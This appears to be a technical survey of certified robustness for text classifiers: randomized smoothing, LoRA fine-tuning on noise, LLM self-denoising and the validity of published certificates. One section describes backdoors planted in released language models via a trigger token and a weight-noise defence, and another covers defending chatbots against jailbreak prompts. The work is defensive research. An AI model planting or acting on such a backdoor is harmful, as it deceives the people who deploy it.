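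The difference probably comes from the kind of noise. A review with random synonyms still consists of real words, all of which appeared in BERT's pre-training. Masking is also familiar, since BERT learned to fill in masked words, although pre-training hid a much smaller share of the text. Gaussian noise produces vectors that don't correspond to any token. The first transformer blocks then receive inputs unlike anything in their pre-training and have to learn to filter out the noise using only the labels of a single task.

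The loss for Gaussian noise also has an additional term that penalizes the model whenever the certified radius does not exceed the largest synonym shift by a set margin. Ye and colleagues didn't test how much of the extra training is due to this term and how much to the noise itself.

### LoRA on noisy images

In *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024), Fu and Wang tested whether training a small set of parameters is enough to adapt a vision transformer to Gaussian noise. They compared full fine-tuning with three parameter-efficient methods: LoRA, prompt tuning and adapters. LoRA changed the query and value matrices at rank 2, and prompt tuning added 100 trainable vectors to the input of every block.

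The table shows certified accuracy, apparently at a radius of zero. At this radius, it only measures how often the vote labels an unchanged image correctly with enough agreement. The numbers of weights are for CIFAR-10:

| Trainable part | Trainable weights | CIFAR-10, $\sigma = 0.25$, radius 0 | CIFAR-10, $\sigma = 1$, radius 0 | ImageNet, $\sigma = 0.5$, radius 0 | ImageNet, $\sigma = 1$, radius 0 |
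|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.081 million (0.09%) | 98.2% | 94.6% | 61.1% | 39.0% |
| Prompts | 0.929 million (1.1%) | 96.6% | 87.4% | 38.7% | 16.0% |
| Adapters | 3.39 million (3.9%) | 93.6% | 82.8% | 24.1% | 11.4% |
| Everything | 86.6 million (100%) | 94.0% | 83.6% | 62.4% | 34.7% |

LoRA beat full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, where it trained less than a thousandth of the network's weights, and roughly matched it on ImageNet. Lowering LoRA's rank to 1 made little difference on CIFAR-10. The number of trainable weights doesn't explain how the methods ranked, because the adapters had the most trainable weights of the three small methods and did worst on ImageNet.

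Fu and Wang's claim that their method is 20 points better than earlier ones on CIFAR-10 is based on an invalid comparison. They label their table's columns by noise level, but their numbers for the earlier methods match the certified accuracies that Jang and colleagues list for radii of 0.25 to 1. A model's result at radius 0 is always at least as high as its result at a larger radius.

The CIFAR-10 results are also suspiciously high. At $\sigma = 1$, Jang and colleagues fully fine-tuned a vision transformer of the same size and put a denoiser in front of it. With the standard loss, their model reached 54.4% at radius 0, compared with 94.6% for LoRA in the table. This might be because Fu and Wang enlarged the images before adding noise. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, and this kind of transformer usually takes 224 by 224, so each original pixel would become 49 pixels with independent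 noise. Averaging these would reduce the noise by a factor of seven, and radii measured on the original image would shrink by the same factor.

If both methods used the same noise, the comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning still suggests that a pre-trained network already contains most of what it needs to classify noisy images, and that a small correction can make this usable. A low-rank correction is limited in how it can change a matrix's norm, but this doesn't matter for smoothing, which doesn't require small weights or narrow intervals.

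Training on noise can ruin a model for ordinary use. On ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.5$, *Certified PEFTSmoothing* reports a clean accuracy of 44.1% after full fine-tuning and only 3.9% with LoRA. Both are lower than the certified accuracy, so they presumably describe the base classifier without noise or voting. A developer who sometimes needs the model without smoothing can switch off the LoRA matrices to recover the original, but after full fine-tuning they would need a second copy of the whole network.

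Fu and Wang also found that one round of fine-tuning can adapt a model to both a new task and the noise about as well as two separate rounds. If this also held for text, a developer could add the noise to the LoRA training that the task needs anyway.

For models behind an online service, they trained a small network that adds a pattern to each image before the noise is added. They couldn't compute gradients without the model's weights, so they estimated them from how the model's answers changed when they varied the pattern. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.25$, this reached 83% certified accuracy, apparently again at radius 0.

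### Leaving out images that the noise has ruined

The problem with the hidden word "love" also occurs with images. After heavy noise is added, a denoiser may turn a picture of one object into a convincing picture of another, which Jang and colleagues call a hallucinated image. A classifier trained on such images with their original labels learns to label the new object as the original one.

The FT-CADIS method makes two or four denoised copies of each training image and has the classifier label them. It trains only on the copies that get the correct label, or on the most promising one if none do. If all copies get the correct label, it also trains on versions of them with small adversarial changes. It repeats this selection at every training step, so copies that the classifier couldn't recognize at first can be included later.

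On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 1$, compared with the standard loss, this lowered certified accuracy from 54.4% to 48.1% at radius 0, but raised it from 28.1% to 32.5% at radius 1 and from 17.3% to 23.7% at radius 1.5. Applying the adversarial changes to all images, including the ruined ones, reduced accuracy at radius 0 to about 11%, barely better than guessing among ten categories.

For ImageNet, Jang and colleagues used LoRA at rank 4. They trained 0.9 million of the classifier's 87 million weights and none of the denoiser's 552 million. The linear head for 1,000 categories had 769,000 of the trained weights. The LoRA matrices inside the encoder had only about 147,000, less than 0.2% of the classifier's weights.

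The table compares this with the best of ten methods that trained a network from scratch for Gaussian noise, and with a larger pre-trained classifier that used the same denoiser without any fine-tuning on noisy or denoised images. Each number is the best result among three noise levels:

| Certified radius | Noise level for LoRA | Trained from scratch, best of ten | Denoiser, no fine-tuning | Denoiser with LoRA |
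|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 57.0% | 71.1% | 71.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 45.0% | 54.3% | 60.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 39.8% | 38.1% | 45.8% |
| 2.0 | 1 | 30.4% | 29.5% | 39.4% |
| 2.5 | 1 | 29.0% | Not reported | 30.7% |

Fine-tuning adds almost nothing at the smallest radius but about ten points at a radius of 2, even though the classifier with LoRA has less than a third as many weights as the one without. It seems that an ordinary classifier can still recognize images with light noise, and that adaptation becomes worthwhile when the noise is heavy.

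The advantage over training from scratch also includes the effects of a larger network, the denoiser and more pre-training data, so it doesn't measure the effect of LoRA alone. On CIFAR-10, where Jang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole classifier, the advantage shrank at a radius of 1 and reversed at 1.5. FT-CADIS reached 80.3% at a radius of 0.25, compared with 73.0% for the methods trained from scratch. The figures were 39.9% and 39.8% at a radius of 1, and 23.5% and 30.4% at 1.5.

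### What is known about LoRA on noisy text

None of the text studies discussed so far compares LoRA, adapters or prompt tuning with full fine-tuning under the same noise. *SAFER* shows that training only the head can be enough for random synonyms, and UniT's results suggest that training the encoder adds a few points. LoRA lies between these two options, so it would probably work for synonyms, given how well the frozen encoder did, but heavy masking and Gaussian noise are harder.

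Work from 2025 or 2026 may have made this comparison, so the question remains open, and the lack of a known result isn't evidence against LoRA. A simple experiment would be to fine-tune the same RoBERTa model on news texts with 90% of the words hidden, once with only a trainable head, once with LoRA and once in full, and then certify all three with the same number of copies.

The results from images may not carry over to text. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can average out some of the Gaussian noise added to an image. Neighbouring words don't resemble each other in this way, so a text model has to use its knowledge of language to make up for a hidden or distorted word. It's unclear whether a low-rank correction is enough to redirect that knowledge to this task.

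### Noise on the weights

Smoothing can also add noise to a model's weights. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this noise to defend against backdoors that an attacker plants in a model before publishing it. For example, the attacker may train the model to give a chosen label whenever a text contains the meaningless token "cf". Developers who download and fine-tune the model can inherit the backdoor.

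The method adds Gaussian noise to the ten layers closest to the output after every training step. It then makes 20 copies of the fine-tuned model, adds fresh noise to each, and combines their votes on randomly altered versions of the text. Before altering the text, it searches for the passage that affects the prediction most, and it alters this passage more heavily to destroy a possible trigger.

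The certificate guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the vote gives the label a clean model would have given without the trigger. On SST-2, He and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 78.92% if the attacker changes up to 10% of the tokens, and 53.75% for up to 50%. The second result contradicts another of their tables, where the largest certified radius for any SST-2 sentence is 48.63%. The proof also assumes that the search finds the trigger and that the noisy model agrees with a clean one on texts without a trigger, which they can guarantee only approximately.

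The method needs only one round of fine-tuning, but each text then requires 20 model runs and a search. Under the strongest attack on SST-2, the weight noise raised BERT's accuracy from 68.62% to 73.25% on texts with a trigger and barely affected clean accuracy. The attack still succeeded 45% of the time.

He and colleagues also used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3, a language model with eight billion weights, and trained 0.44% of them. Under the same attack, it correctly classified 84.76% of the texts with a trigger. This is accuracy under one attack, not certified accuracy, and Llama 3 differs from BERT in too many ways for a comparison to show whether LoRA helped or hurt.

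## Can a language model repair its own noisy input instead of being retrained?

A developer who can't fine-tune a model on noisy text can repair the text before the model classifies it. One large language model can both repair and classify the text. The certificate remains valid as long as the repair uses only the noisy copy. But so far, filling in hidden words has contributed little to certificates for text, and the largest reported gains depend on steps that the proof doesn't cover.

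### Why the certificate survives a repair

Denoised smoothing adds a denoiser to randomized smoothing. For each vote, the system adds noise to the input, the denoiser repairs the noisy copy, and an unchanged classifier labels the result. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method for images. A trained denoiser raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet classifier from 4% to 33% at a radius of about 0.5.

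If $D$ is the denoiser and $f$ the classifier, the votes come from

$$h(z) = f(D(z)),$$

where $z$ is the noisy copy. The smoothing certificate holds for any base classifier, so it also holds for $h$, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out for images. With masking noise, the original and the attacked text produce the same copy whenever the mask hides all the attacker's words. The same copy leads to the same repair and the same label, even if the repair is poor.

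The repair may be random, as text generation often is, because identical copies still have the same probability of each label, which is enough for the bound. But $D$ must not use the original text, the hidden words or the other copies, because an attacker's changes could affect all of these. A chatbot must therefore repair each copy in a separate conversation.

Repairing the input doesn't reduce the amount of noise needed, so the mask must still hide more than half of the words to certify even one change. Repair can only help by raising the share of correct votes.

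### One review from noise to vote

In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) used the language model Alpaca as both denoiser and classifier, without training it for either task. One SST-2 review in their prompts reads "apparently reassembled from the cutting-room floor of any given daytime soap". If the noise hid seven of its eleven words, only "reassembled", "cutting-room", "any" and "daytime" might remain.

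The system first prompts Alpaca to replace every blank with a suitable word, so that the sentence sounds natural and keeps its length. It then uses a second prompt to classify the completed sentence as positive or negative. It repeats this for 500 copies of the sentence, each with its own random mask, and counts the labels.

If an attacker changes one word, the changed word remains visible in four elevenths (36.4%) of the copies. To certify the review as negative against any such change, more than 86.4% of the votes must be negative. Establishing this with 95% confidence requires about 445 negative votes out of 500.

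With only 5% of the words hidden, Ji and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 90.0% on SST-2 and 84.0% on AG News, compared with 89.0% and 85.0% for Alpaca without noise. Under an attack that misspells words, self-denoising raised accuracy from 52.0% to 64.5% on SST-2 and from 58.5% to 70.0% on AG News. But hiding 5% of the words can't certify even one change, so the classifier that reached these accuracies has no useful certificates.

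### The certificates came from deleting the blanks

When most of the words are missing, a model that fills in the blanks may change the sentence's meaning. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, therefore also lets the system delete the blanks and classify the remaining words. In the 2024 version, Alpaca fills in the blanks when up to 60% of the words are masked, and the system deletes the blanks when more are masked.

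For the certificates, Ji and colleagues chose the best masking rate for each share of words that an attacker may change:

| Words the attacker may change | SST-2, words hidden | AG News, words hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2% | 20% | 50% |
| 3% | 30% | 70% |
| 4% | 30% | 80% |
| 5% | 70% | 80% |
| 6% | 80% | 80% |
| 7% | 80% | 90% |
| 8–10% | 90% | 90% |

The entries up to 50% are too low to certify even one changed word, so they make sense only if the attacker can't change anything. In a 20-word sentence, 4% is less than one word, and so is 2% of a 40-word news text. The results in these rows are therefore probably just accuracy under light noise.

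In all the other entries, the mask hides at least 70% of the words and the system deletes the blanks, so Alpaca never filled in a word in any setting that could certify a real change.

When an attacker may change 5% of the words, Ji and colleagues report certified accuracies 11.5% higher than RanMASK's on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News. These are probably relative gains, since the paper reports its other improvements that way. They tested 100 texts per dataset, so the SST-2 gain amounts to ten texts at most. The RanMASK baseline here is Alpaca without fine-tuning, which was given texts full of mask markers. The gain suggests that Alpaca classifies a few leftover words more accurately without the markers, but it doesn't show that Alpaca can repair text.

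The certificates also appear to use RanMASK's approximation for the votes an attacker can take away, and this approximation can certify a text that isn't robust.

In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) fine-tuned one BERT model to fill in masked words in texts from the dataset and left a second BERT model, the classifier, unchanged. They report that this defence withstood attacks as well as or better than others, including RanMASK. They also adapted RanMASK's proof to their method, but the masking rate they give for their experiments, 30%, is too low to certify even one changed word.

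### How *CluCERT* makes and filters its copies

*CluCERT* replaces the slow repair with a synonym lookup. It starts with a step called Refine, in which a language model ranks the words by importance and keeps a fixed number of them. The system then makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text and replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms. The synonyms come from WordNet, the nearest neighbours of word vectors, and specialized word lists.

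A BERT model turns each copy into a vector, and the system groups copies with similar vectors. It keeps the largest group, assuming that copies with a distorted meaning are scattered among the smaller ones. In the experiments, the system also discarded copies whose similarity to the original fell below a threshold. ChatGPT-3.5 labels the copies, and the remaining labels are counted as votes to determine the final label and the radius.

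The table shows the average certified radius in words for 2,000 examples from each dataset. GSM8K consists of mathematical word problems, and every method used Refine:

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| *CluCERT* without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| *CluCERT* | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Clustering adds 0.07 to 0.13 words. More than half of the gain over self-denoising comes from the synonyms, which also save time because the language model no longer has to write 1,000 completed texts. *CluCERT* reports that it processes an input about 6.8 times as fast as self-denoising.

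### Does the proof cover these steps?

*CluCERT* claims that its theorem covers any replacement of up to $d$ words, even with words of opposite meaning, but not insertions or deletions. The theorem certifies a label if its lead over every other label exceeds $2\gamma\Delta$. Here $\Delta$ is the probability that a copy keeps at least one changed word, as in the masking certificate, and $\gamma$ is meant to describe how often such a copy gets a different label.

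The proof assumes that the original and the attacked text lead to the same repaired copy whenever the noise covers all the changed words. This is true if the repair uses only the masked text, but a synonym lookup needs the hidden word. Suppose an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", and the noise then replaces that word. One copy gets a synonym of "thoughtful" and the other a synonym of "polite", so the two can differ even though the noise covered the change. *SAFER* handles this by calculating how much the sets of possible substitutes overlap, but *CluCERT* has no such term.

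The filter causes another problem. Suppose 700 of 1,000 copies are labelled positive, and an attacker can affect 27.6% of all copies. Without a filter, the positive share could fall from 70% to 42.4%, so there is no certificate. If the filter keeps 600 copies, 540 of them positive, subtracting 27.6 points from the new share of 90% leaves 62.4%, which looks safe.

But the attacker can still affect 276 copies, and all of them could be positive copies that the filter kept. If they turn negative, only 264 of the 600 (44%) remain positive, and the certificate would be false. An attack could also change which group is the largest, and it changes the original text that the threshold compares each copy to. The filter therefore depends on the input in a way that the proof doesn't account for.

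*CluCERT* includes a theorem that the radius grows if clustering raises the winning label's share and lowers the others. The theorem doesn't prove that the old limit on an attacker's influence still applies to the filtered votes. A method that depends on the input can still be certified. Huang and colleagues let the deletion rate in AdaptDel depend on the length of the text, but they derived a new bound for it.

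A valid filter would evaluate each copy separately and count discarded copies as votes for a third label. In the example, 54% of all copies would then be positive, 6% negative and 40% discarded. The lead over "negative" would rise from 40 points without the filter to 48, but it would have to exceed 55.2. Such a filter could help, though much less than one would expect from the 90%.

Refine also weakens the guarantee, because the radius counts changes to the shortened text. Suppose Refine reduces a review to "dull plot saved brilliant acting". If an attacker replaces "dull" with a word that the model ranks lower, Refine might return "plot saved brilliant acting ending" instead, so one change to the review alters all five positions in the shortened text. Running Refine on each noisy copy would avoid this, but would require another model call per vote.

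*CluCERT* approximates $\gamma$ by the winning share of the votes, but defines it as the worst case over all attacks and masks. With a deterministic repair, $\gamma$ equals 1 if any attack can change the label of even one copy.

The GSM8K results suggest that these issues matter in practice. In a problem where Tom has three apples, replacing "three" with "nine" normally changes the correct answer, but a certificate against any one-word replacement would still guarantee the old one. The noise would also have to hide more than half of the problem, usually including some of its numbers. An average radius above one word is therefore implausible as a guarantee against arbitrary replacements. RanMASK's 0.80 is also hard to explain, so something in the evaluation may inflate all the radii. It's safer to treat the radii as estimates of stability under synonym changes than as proven certificates.

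### Repairs that change the meaning

If a changed word remains visible, the language model may fill in the hidden words to match it. Suppose a favourable review calls a film stirring, funny and transporting, and an attacker replaces "transporting" with "exhausting". If the first two adjectives are hidden, the language model might fill in "long" and "loud", spreading the attacker's meaning to words the attacker never changed. This doesn't invalidate a masking certificate, which already counts every copy with a visible changed word as lost, but it can make the model easier to attack beyond the certified radius.

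A repair can also invent a sentiment when there is no attack. If the blanks hide every word of praise or criticism, the model has to guess. For the review of the "daytime soap", it might write "cleverly reassembled from the cutting-room treasures of any great daytime drama". The classifier would then correctly label a sentence that the reviewer never wrote. A model that tends to fill blanks with praise would reduce the votes for the negative label on negative reviews and could certify some of them as positive.

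Jang and colleagues dealt with such hallucinations in images by fine-tuning the classifier, but repairing the input was supposed to make that training unnecessary.

For every vote, a model that fills in the blanks has to generate a repaired copy as well as classify it. For a 40-word news text, it has to write about 40 words to repair the copy and only one to label it. Deleting the blanks avoids this extra generation.

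### Closed models and free text

These methods need only a model's answers, so they also work for models available only through an API. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certified GPT-4o as a detector of harmful requests. They replaced randomly chosen tokens in each request with other tokens, then prompted the model to reconstruct the request before classifying it. The average certified radius was 2.02 tokens on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests.

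This guarantee covers only the label "harmful" and only token replacements, not insertions or deletions. A detector that flagged every request would get an even larger radius, so the radius means little without the false alarm rate. With any closed model, the certificate also applies only to the version that produced the votes, which the provider may replace without notice.

A vote needs answers that the system can count, such as class labels. Counting also works in the GSM8K experiment because ChatGPT-3.5 returned only a final number. Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so Chen and colleagues describe a version in which a judge marks each response as safe or unsafe. The certificate would then guarantee a minimum probability that the judge marks a response to a noisy copy as safe. It wouldn't guarantee that the response stays the same or that the judge is right. Chen and colleagues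 consider useful certificates of this kind difficult to obtain, and they certify only detectors in their experiments.

Ji and colleagues tested self-denoising on free text, but without certificates, to protect the chatbot Vicuna from prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Under an attack that adapted to the defence, Vicuna recognized and refused up to 68% of the harmful requests, compared with 28% without self-denoising. Each decision used ten copies of the prompt with at most 30% of the words hidden. Even if all ten copies give the same answer, this shows with 95% confidence only that at least 74% of all possible masked copies would do so, and hiding 30% of the words is too little to certify robustness to even a one-word change.

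## What does certification cost in accuracy and computation, and what do the published figures mean?

A certified classifier can do worse than an ordinary one by misclassifying texts that the ordinary one gets right, or by classifying texts correctly without certifying them. For BERT on Yelp reviews, these two losses total at least five points, and each certificate takes thousands of runs of the model. Figures from different papers are rarely comparable, and even two figures in the same table can describe different classifiers.

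### Accuracy given up and answers left uncertified

Certified accuracy is the product of clean accuracy and the share of correct answers that have a certificate. Ye and colleagues measured both for CISS, which adds Gaussian noise to features inside the network, and for UniT, which adds it to the word vectors. Training in both methods includes the penalty

$$\max(\hat{R} - R + 1,\; 0),$$

where $R$ is the certified radius and $\hat{R}$ is the largest shift that synonyms can cause. Ye and colleagues also tried a strict penalty, which replaces $\hat{R}$ with an overestimate, and a lax one, which replaces it with an underestimate. The overestimate assumes that every coordinate moves as far as the one that moves most, and the underestimate assumes that every coordinate moves only as far as the one that moves least.

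They gave no accuracy for an undefended BERT on these reviews, so the fourth column compares each model with the lax version of the same method:

| Method and penalty | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy given up (points) | Correct but uncertified (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISS, lax | 96.34% | 0.78% | 0 | 95.56 |
| CISS, usual | 93.88% | 88.60% | 2.46 | 5.28 |
| CISS, strict | 89.57% | 89.18% | 6.77 | 0.39 |
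| UniT, lax | 96.72% | 1.05% | 0 | 95.67 |
| UniT, usual | 93.86% | 91.24% | 2.86 | 2.62 |
| UniT, strict | 90.37% | 89.60% | 6.35 | 0.77 |

The lax versions have the highest clean accuracy and almost no certificates. For example, if synonyms can move four coordinates by up to 0.1, 1, 1 and 2, the largest total shift is about 2.45, but the lax version underestimates it as 0.2. Its penalty therefore disappears once the radius reaches 1.2, after which training no longer pushes the model to become more stable under noise and can focus on accuracy. The certificate still requires a radius of 2.45, so a review with a radius of 1.3 gets no certificate, just like one with a radius of zero.

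The fourth column probably understates the loss, because even the lax models have to classify texts with added Gaussian noise. Ye and colleagues trained a BERT model on random synonyms instead of Gaussian noise, and it reached 98.4% clean accuracy on a sample of Yelp reviews.

With the usual penalty, CISS and UniT have almost the same clean accuracy, but UniT leaves only half as many correct answers uncertified.

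*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) claims that its method, CISS, finds the best trade-off between robustness and accuracy without tuning the noise level. The Yelp results show that the trade-off still depends on the penalty. The strict version of CISS certified slightly more reviews than the usual one, but its clean accuracy was over four points lower.

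### What a vote costs

In the earlier example of a 100-word text with $\sigma = 2$, the certificate required a winning share of 0.994. If the true share were lower than that, the chance that $n$ copies all got the same label would be less than $0.994^n$. A confidence of 99.9% requires this chance to be at most 0.001, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.001}{\ln 0.994} \approx 1{,}148.$$

The model therefore has to classify 1,148 noisy copies of one text, even if every vote agrees. If 0.3% of the copies get a different label, it takes about 5,700. The number of copies grows quickly as the required share approaches 100%:

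| Winning share to prove | Copies needed if all votes agree |
|---|---|
| 90% | 66 |
| 99% | 688 |
| 99.4% | 1,148 |
| 99.9% | 6,905 |
| 99.99% | 69,075 |

The number of copies also limits the certified radius. With the 9,000 copies per text that Ye and colleagues used, no text can have a radius above about $3.17\sigma$. A radius of $4\sigma$ would take about 218,000 copies. They say they chose 9,000 because their computing power was limited. They describe certifying the whole test set, which for Yelp means 126,670 reviews and over 1.1 billion runs of BERT, or about 13 days at a thousand runs per second.

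Predicting a label takes far fewer copies than certifying it. UniT's prediction procedure returns the most common label if its lead over the runner-up is too large to be chance, and otherwise returns no label. When there are two possible labels, 67 votes out of 100 copies are enough to return a label with 99.9% confidence. A developer could therefore run 100 copies of every incoming text and use the full number only for texts where a certificate matters.

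IBP takes longer to train than smoothing but certifies faster. The small convolutional network of Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 reviews in five seconds. At a thousand runs per second, a smoothed model that needs 5,000 runs per review would take about 80 minutes to certify the same number. For its comparison, *SAFER* trained the IBP models for 60 epochs on IMDB and the smoothed models for 10.

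The kind of noise also affects the running time. Huang and colleagues report that AdaptDel certifies spam emails 372% faster than RanMASK, or nearly five times as fast. Deleting words shortens the copies, whereas masking replaces each word with a marker that the transformer still has to process. AdaptDel was also 20% faster than deletion at a fixed rate because it deletes more words from long emails.

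### Which figures can be compared?

The table gives one main result for each method. It leaves out *CluCERT* and self-denoising because their proofs don't appear to cover every step. A dash means that the researchers gave no such figure:

| Method | Changes covered | Data and model | Trained part | Clean, undefended model | Clean, with the method | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Jia and colleagues | All listed synonyms | IMDB, convolutional network | All layers above the word vectors | 89% | 81% | 74.2% |
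| *SAFER* | All listed synonyms | IMDB, BERT | Top layer | 91% | – | 87.35% |
| UniT, random synonyms | All listed synonyms | IMDB, BERT | Apparently all weights | – | 87.87% (different test) | 89.04% |
| CISS | All listed synonyms | Yelp, BERT | Apparently all weights | – | 93.88% | 88.60% |
| UniT, Gaussian noise | All listed synonyms | Yelp, BERT | Apparently all weights | – | 93.86% | 91.24% |
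| IBP on a transformer | All listed synonyms | SST-2, small transformer | All layers | 82.0% | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| Linear relaxation | One listed synonym | SST-2, small transformer | All layers, ordinary training | 82.0% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| Merged misspellings | One typo inside every word | SST-2, BERT | BERT, ordinary fine-tuning | 93.8% | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| LipsLev | One character edit | SST-2, convolutional network | All layers | 86–89% (other sentences) | 69.69% | 18.69% |
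| RanMASK, tested by Huang and colleagues | A few replaced words | IMDB, RoBERTa | Apparently all weights | 93.48% | 86.87% | 2.33 words on average |
| AdaptDel | A few edited words | IMDB, RoBERTa | Apparently all weights | 93.48% | 87.99% | 2.86 words on average |

CISS and the Gaussian version of UniT can be compared directly because Ye and colleagues tested both on the same reviews. RanMASK and AdaptDel are also comparable, since Huang and colleagues used the same RoBERTa model and training procedure for both. The averages understate AdaptDel's lead, because its certificates also cover inserted and deleted words. The two small transformers differ only in their training and proof. The one trained with IBP is certified on 11.6 percentage points more of the sentences, against a larger set of changes.

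The first three rows use the same dataset and kind of perturbation set, but may use different synonym lists and test reviews. *SAFER* reports 79.74% certified accuracy for the IBP network of Jia and colleagues, rather than 74.2%. The choice of test reviews alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and published results for *SAFER*'s own method on BERT differ by as much as 18 points.

Choosing the best settings can also inflate a result. Ye and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings for UniT's loss on IMDB. Most scored between 86% and 89%, and none exceeded the 89.04% in the table. The tuning results and the main result appear to come from the same test reviews, so part of UniT's lead over the other training losses may be luck.

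### When certified accuracy exceeds clean accuracy

Ye and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 89.04% for UniT on IMDB, which is higher than the 87.87% clean accuracy in brackets beside it, so the two figures must come from different tests. Certified accuracy is higher than clean accuracy for five of the seven versions of the training loss they compare in the same table, so this isn't a single misprint.

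According to their appendix, they measured certified accuracy with *SAFER*'s method. They drew a sample of test reviews (apparently 1,250, as in *SAFER*), made 5,000 copies of each with random synonyms, and averaged BERT's predictions. The certified figures therefore describe the smoothed classifier on that sample.

The appendix doesn't explain the figures in brackets. They don't fit a sample of that size, so they must come from a different number of reviews, perhaps all 25,000 in the test set. They probably describe the base classifier, which classifies each review once without substituting random synonyms.

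Either difference could produce the odd result. Accuracy on a sample of 1,250 reviews can easily be a point or two higher than on the full test set. The vote can also be more accurate than the base classifier. Suppose BERT misclassifies a review because of one unusual word. Most copies replace that word, so BERT may label 95% of them correctly, and the review can still get a certificate.

With the figures in brackets, the share of correct answers that have a certificate would be 101.3%. Subtracting 89.04% from 87.87% therefore doesn't show how much certification reduces accuracy on IMDB. To calculate that, we would need Ye and colleagues to report how many of the 1,250 reviews the smoothed classifier labels correctly, with or without a certificate.

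### When an attack finds more errors than the certificate allows

Ye and colleagues also attacked their models with TextBugger on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts per dataset. Accuracy under attack was lower than certified accuracy on all four:

| Dataset | UniT, certified | UniT, under attack | PGD training, certified | PGD training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 89.04% | 72.7% | 87.52% | 62.0% |
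| SST-2 | 93.02% | 89.8% | 90.28% | 87.6% |
| Yelp | 97.87% | 96.9% | 97.86% | 92.4% |
| AG News | 94.31% | 87.6% | 93.98% | 85.5% |

If the attack had stayed within the synonym lists and targeted the smoothed classifier, this result would mean that many certificates were false. Chance probably doesn't explain the 16-point gap on IMDB. At 99% confidence, only about 12 of 1,250 reviews should get a false certificate, and the two samples of reviews are unlikely to differ that much.

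A more likely explanation is that TextBugger made changes that the certificate doesn't cover. The original attack misspells words as well as replacing them with similar ones. Ye and colleagues don't state which of these changes they allowed or whether the replacements came from the certified lists. A single misspelling, such as "graet" for "great", is outside the synonym set, so the certificate doesn't rule out a wrong label.

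The attack may also have targeted a different classifier from the one certified. The certificate covers the vote over 5,000 copies, whereas an attack on BERT itself only has to change one prediction. Ye and colleagues don't report which they attacked, but it was probably BERT alone, because attacking the vote would require thousands of runs for every attempted change.

The attack results are still useful for comparing training losses. UniT's certified accuracy on IMDB is only 1.5 points higher than with PGD training, but its accuracy under attack is 10.7 points higher. UniT's loss seems to make BERT more stable under changes that the certificate doesn't cover. A developer could test the certificates by attacking the full vote with listed synonyms only. If the attack changed the label of more than a tiny share of certified reviews, the proof or the code would be wrong.

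### Short texts and unequal classes

An average radius can obscure how many texts have no certificate. AdaptDel's mean radius on Yelp is 0.99 words, but Huang and colleagues note that the median certified set contains only the original text. At least half of the reviews therefore have no certificate against even a single edit.

Huang and colleagues divided each test set into quarters by length and found that certified accuracy for a fixed number of edits was higher on longer texts. On Yelp and IMDB, AdaptDel's advantage over a fixed deletion rate was clear only in the longest quarter. On the news dataset LUN, AdaptDel+ did worse than the other methods on the shortest texts.

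Heavy deletion can also favour one label on short texts. If the noise deletes each word with a probability of 90%, 12% of the copies of a 20-word review are empty. The base classifier has to give all the empty copies the same label, say "positive". A negative review of 20 words can then get at most 88% of the votes for "negative", so it can be certified against at most four replaced words, while a positive one can be certified against six. If a text has six words or fewer, more than half of its copies are empty, so the smoothed classifier always labels it "positive".

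This calculation shows how the noise can harm one class, but none of the text studies here reports accuracy by class. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which using the same amount of noise for every input led to unequal accuracy between classes. That research concerns noise added to numbers, such as pixel values, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of deleting words.

When a certificate has to cover every synonym of every word, long texts are at a disadvantage rather than short ones. Whether smoothing puts short texts at a disadvantage therefore depends on the perturbation set.

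### Are the perturbation sets too narrow?

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that researchers took their idea of robustness from images and that it is too narrow for language. A classifier that is robust to synonyms on "the movie was good" also gets "the film was nice" right, but it may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller", which expresses much the same opinion.

Negation is a harder problem, because adding "not" to "the movie was good" should reverse the label. A certificate only proves that a label stays the same, so it can't show that a classifier handles negation correctly. Heavy noise may make negation harder to recognize, because most noisy copies that still contain "good" have lost "not".

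The sets can also include changes that they shouldn't. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that "good" and "bad" are often close together in word-vector spaces because they occur in similar contexts. Lists built from vectors that keep antonyms apart reduce this problem, but they can still contain strange substitutes. In an example from Ye and colleagues, "last night" becomes "last nuit", "women" becomes "daughter" and "before" becomes "avant". A model trained on such copies has to learn to handle sentences that hardly anyone would write, which may lower its accuracy somewhat on normal ones.

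La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose a broader test. A developer picks a linguistic rule, such as negating the opinion, and uses templates to generate texts that follow it. The model passes if its accuracy on these texts falls no more than a small margin $\tau$ below its usual accuracy. For example, a model with 90% accuracy and a margin of five points needs at least 85% on the negated texts. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's summary of the experiments reports that models trained to withstand word swaps, for example with IBP, were not robust to changes in syntax and meaning.

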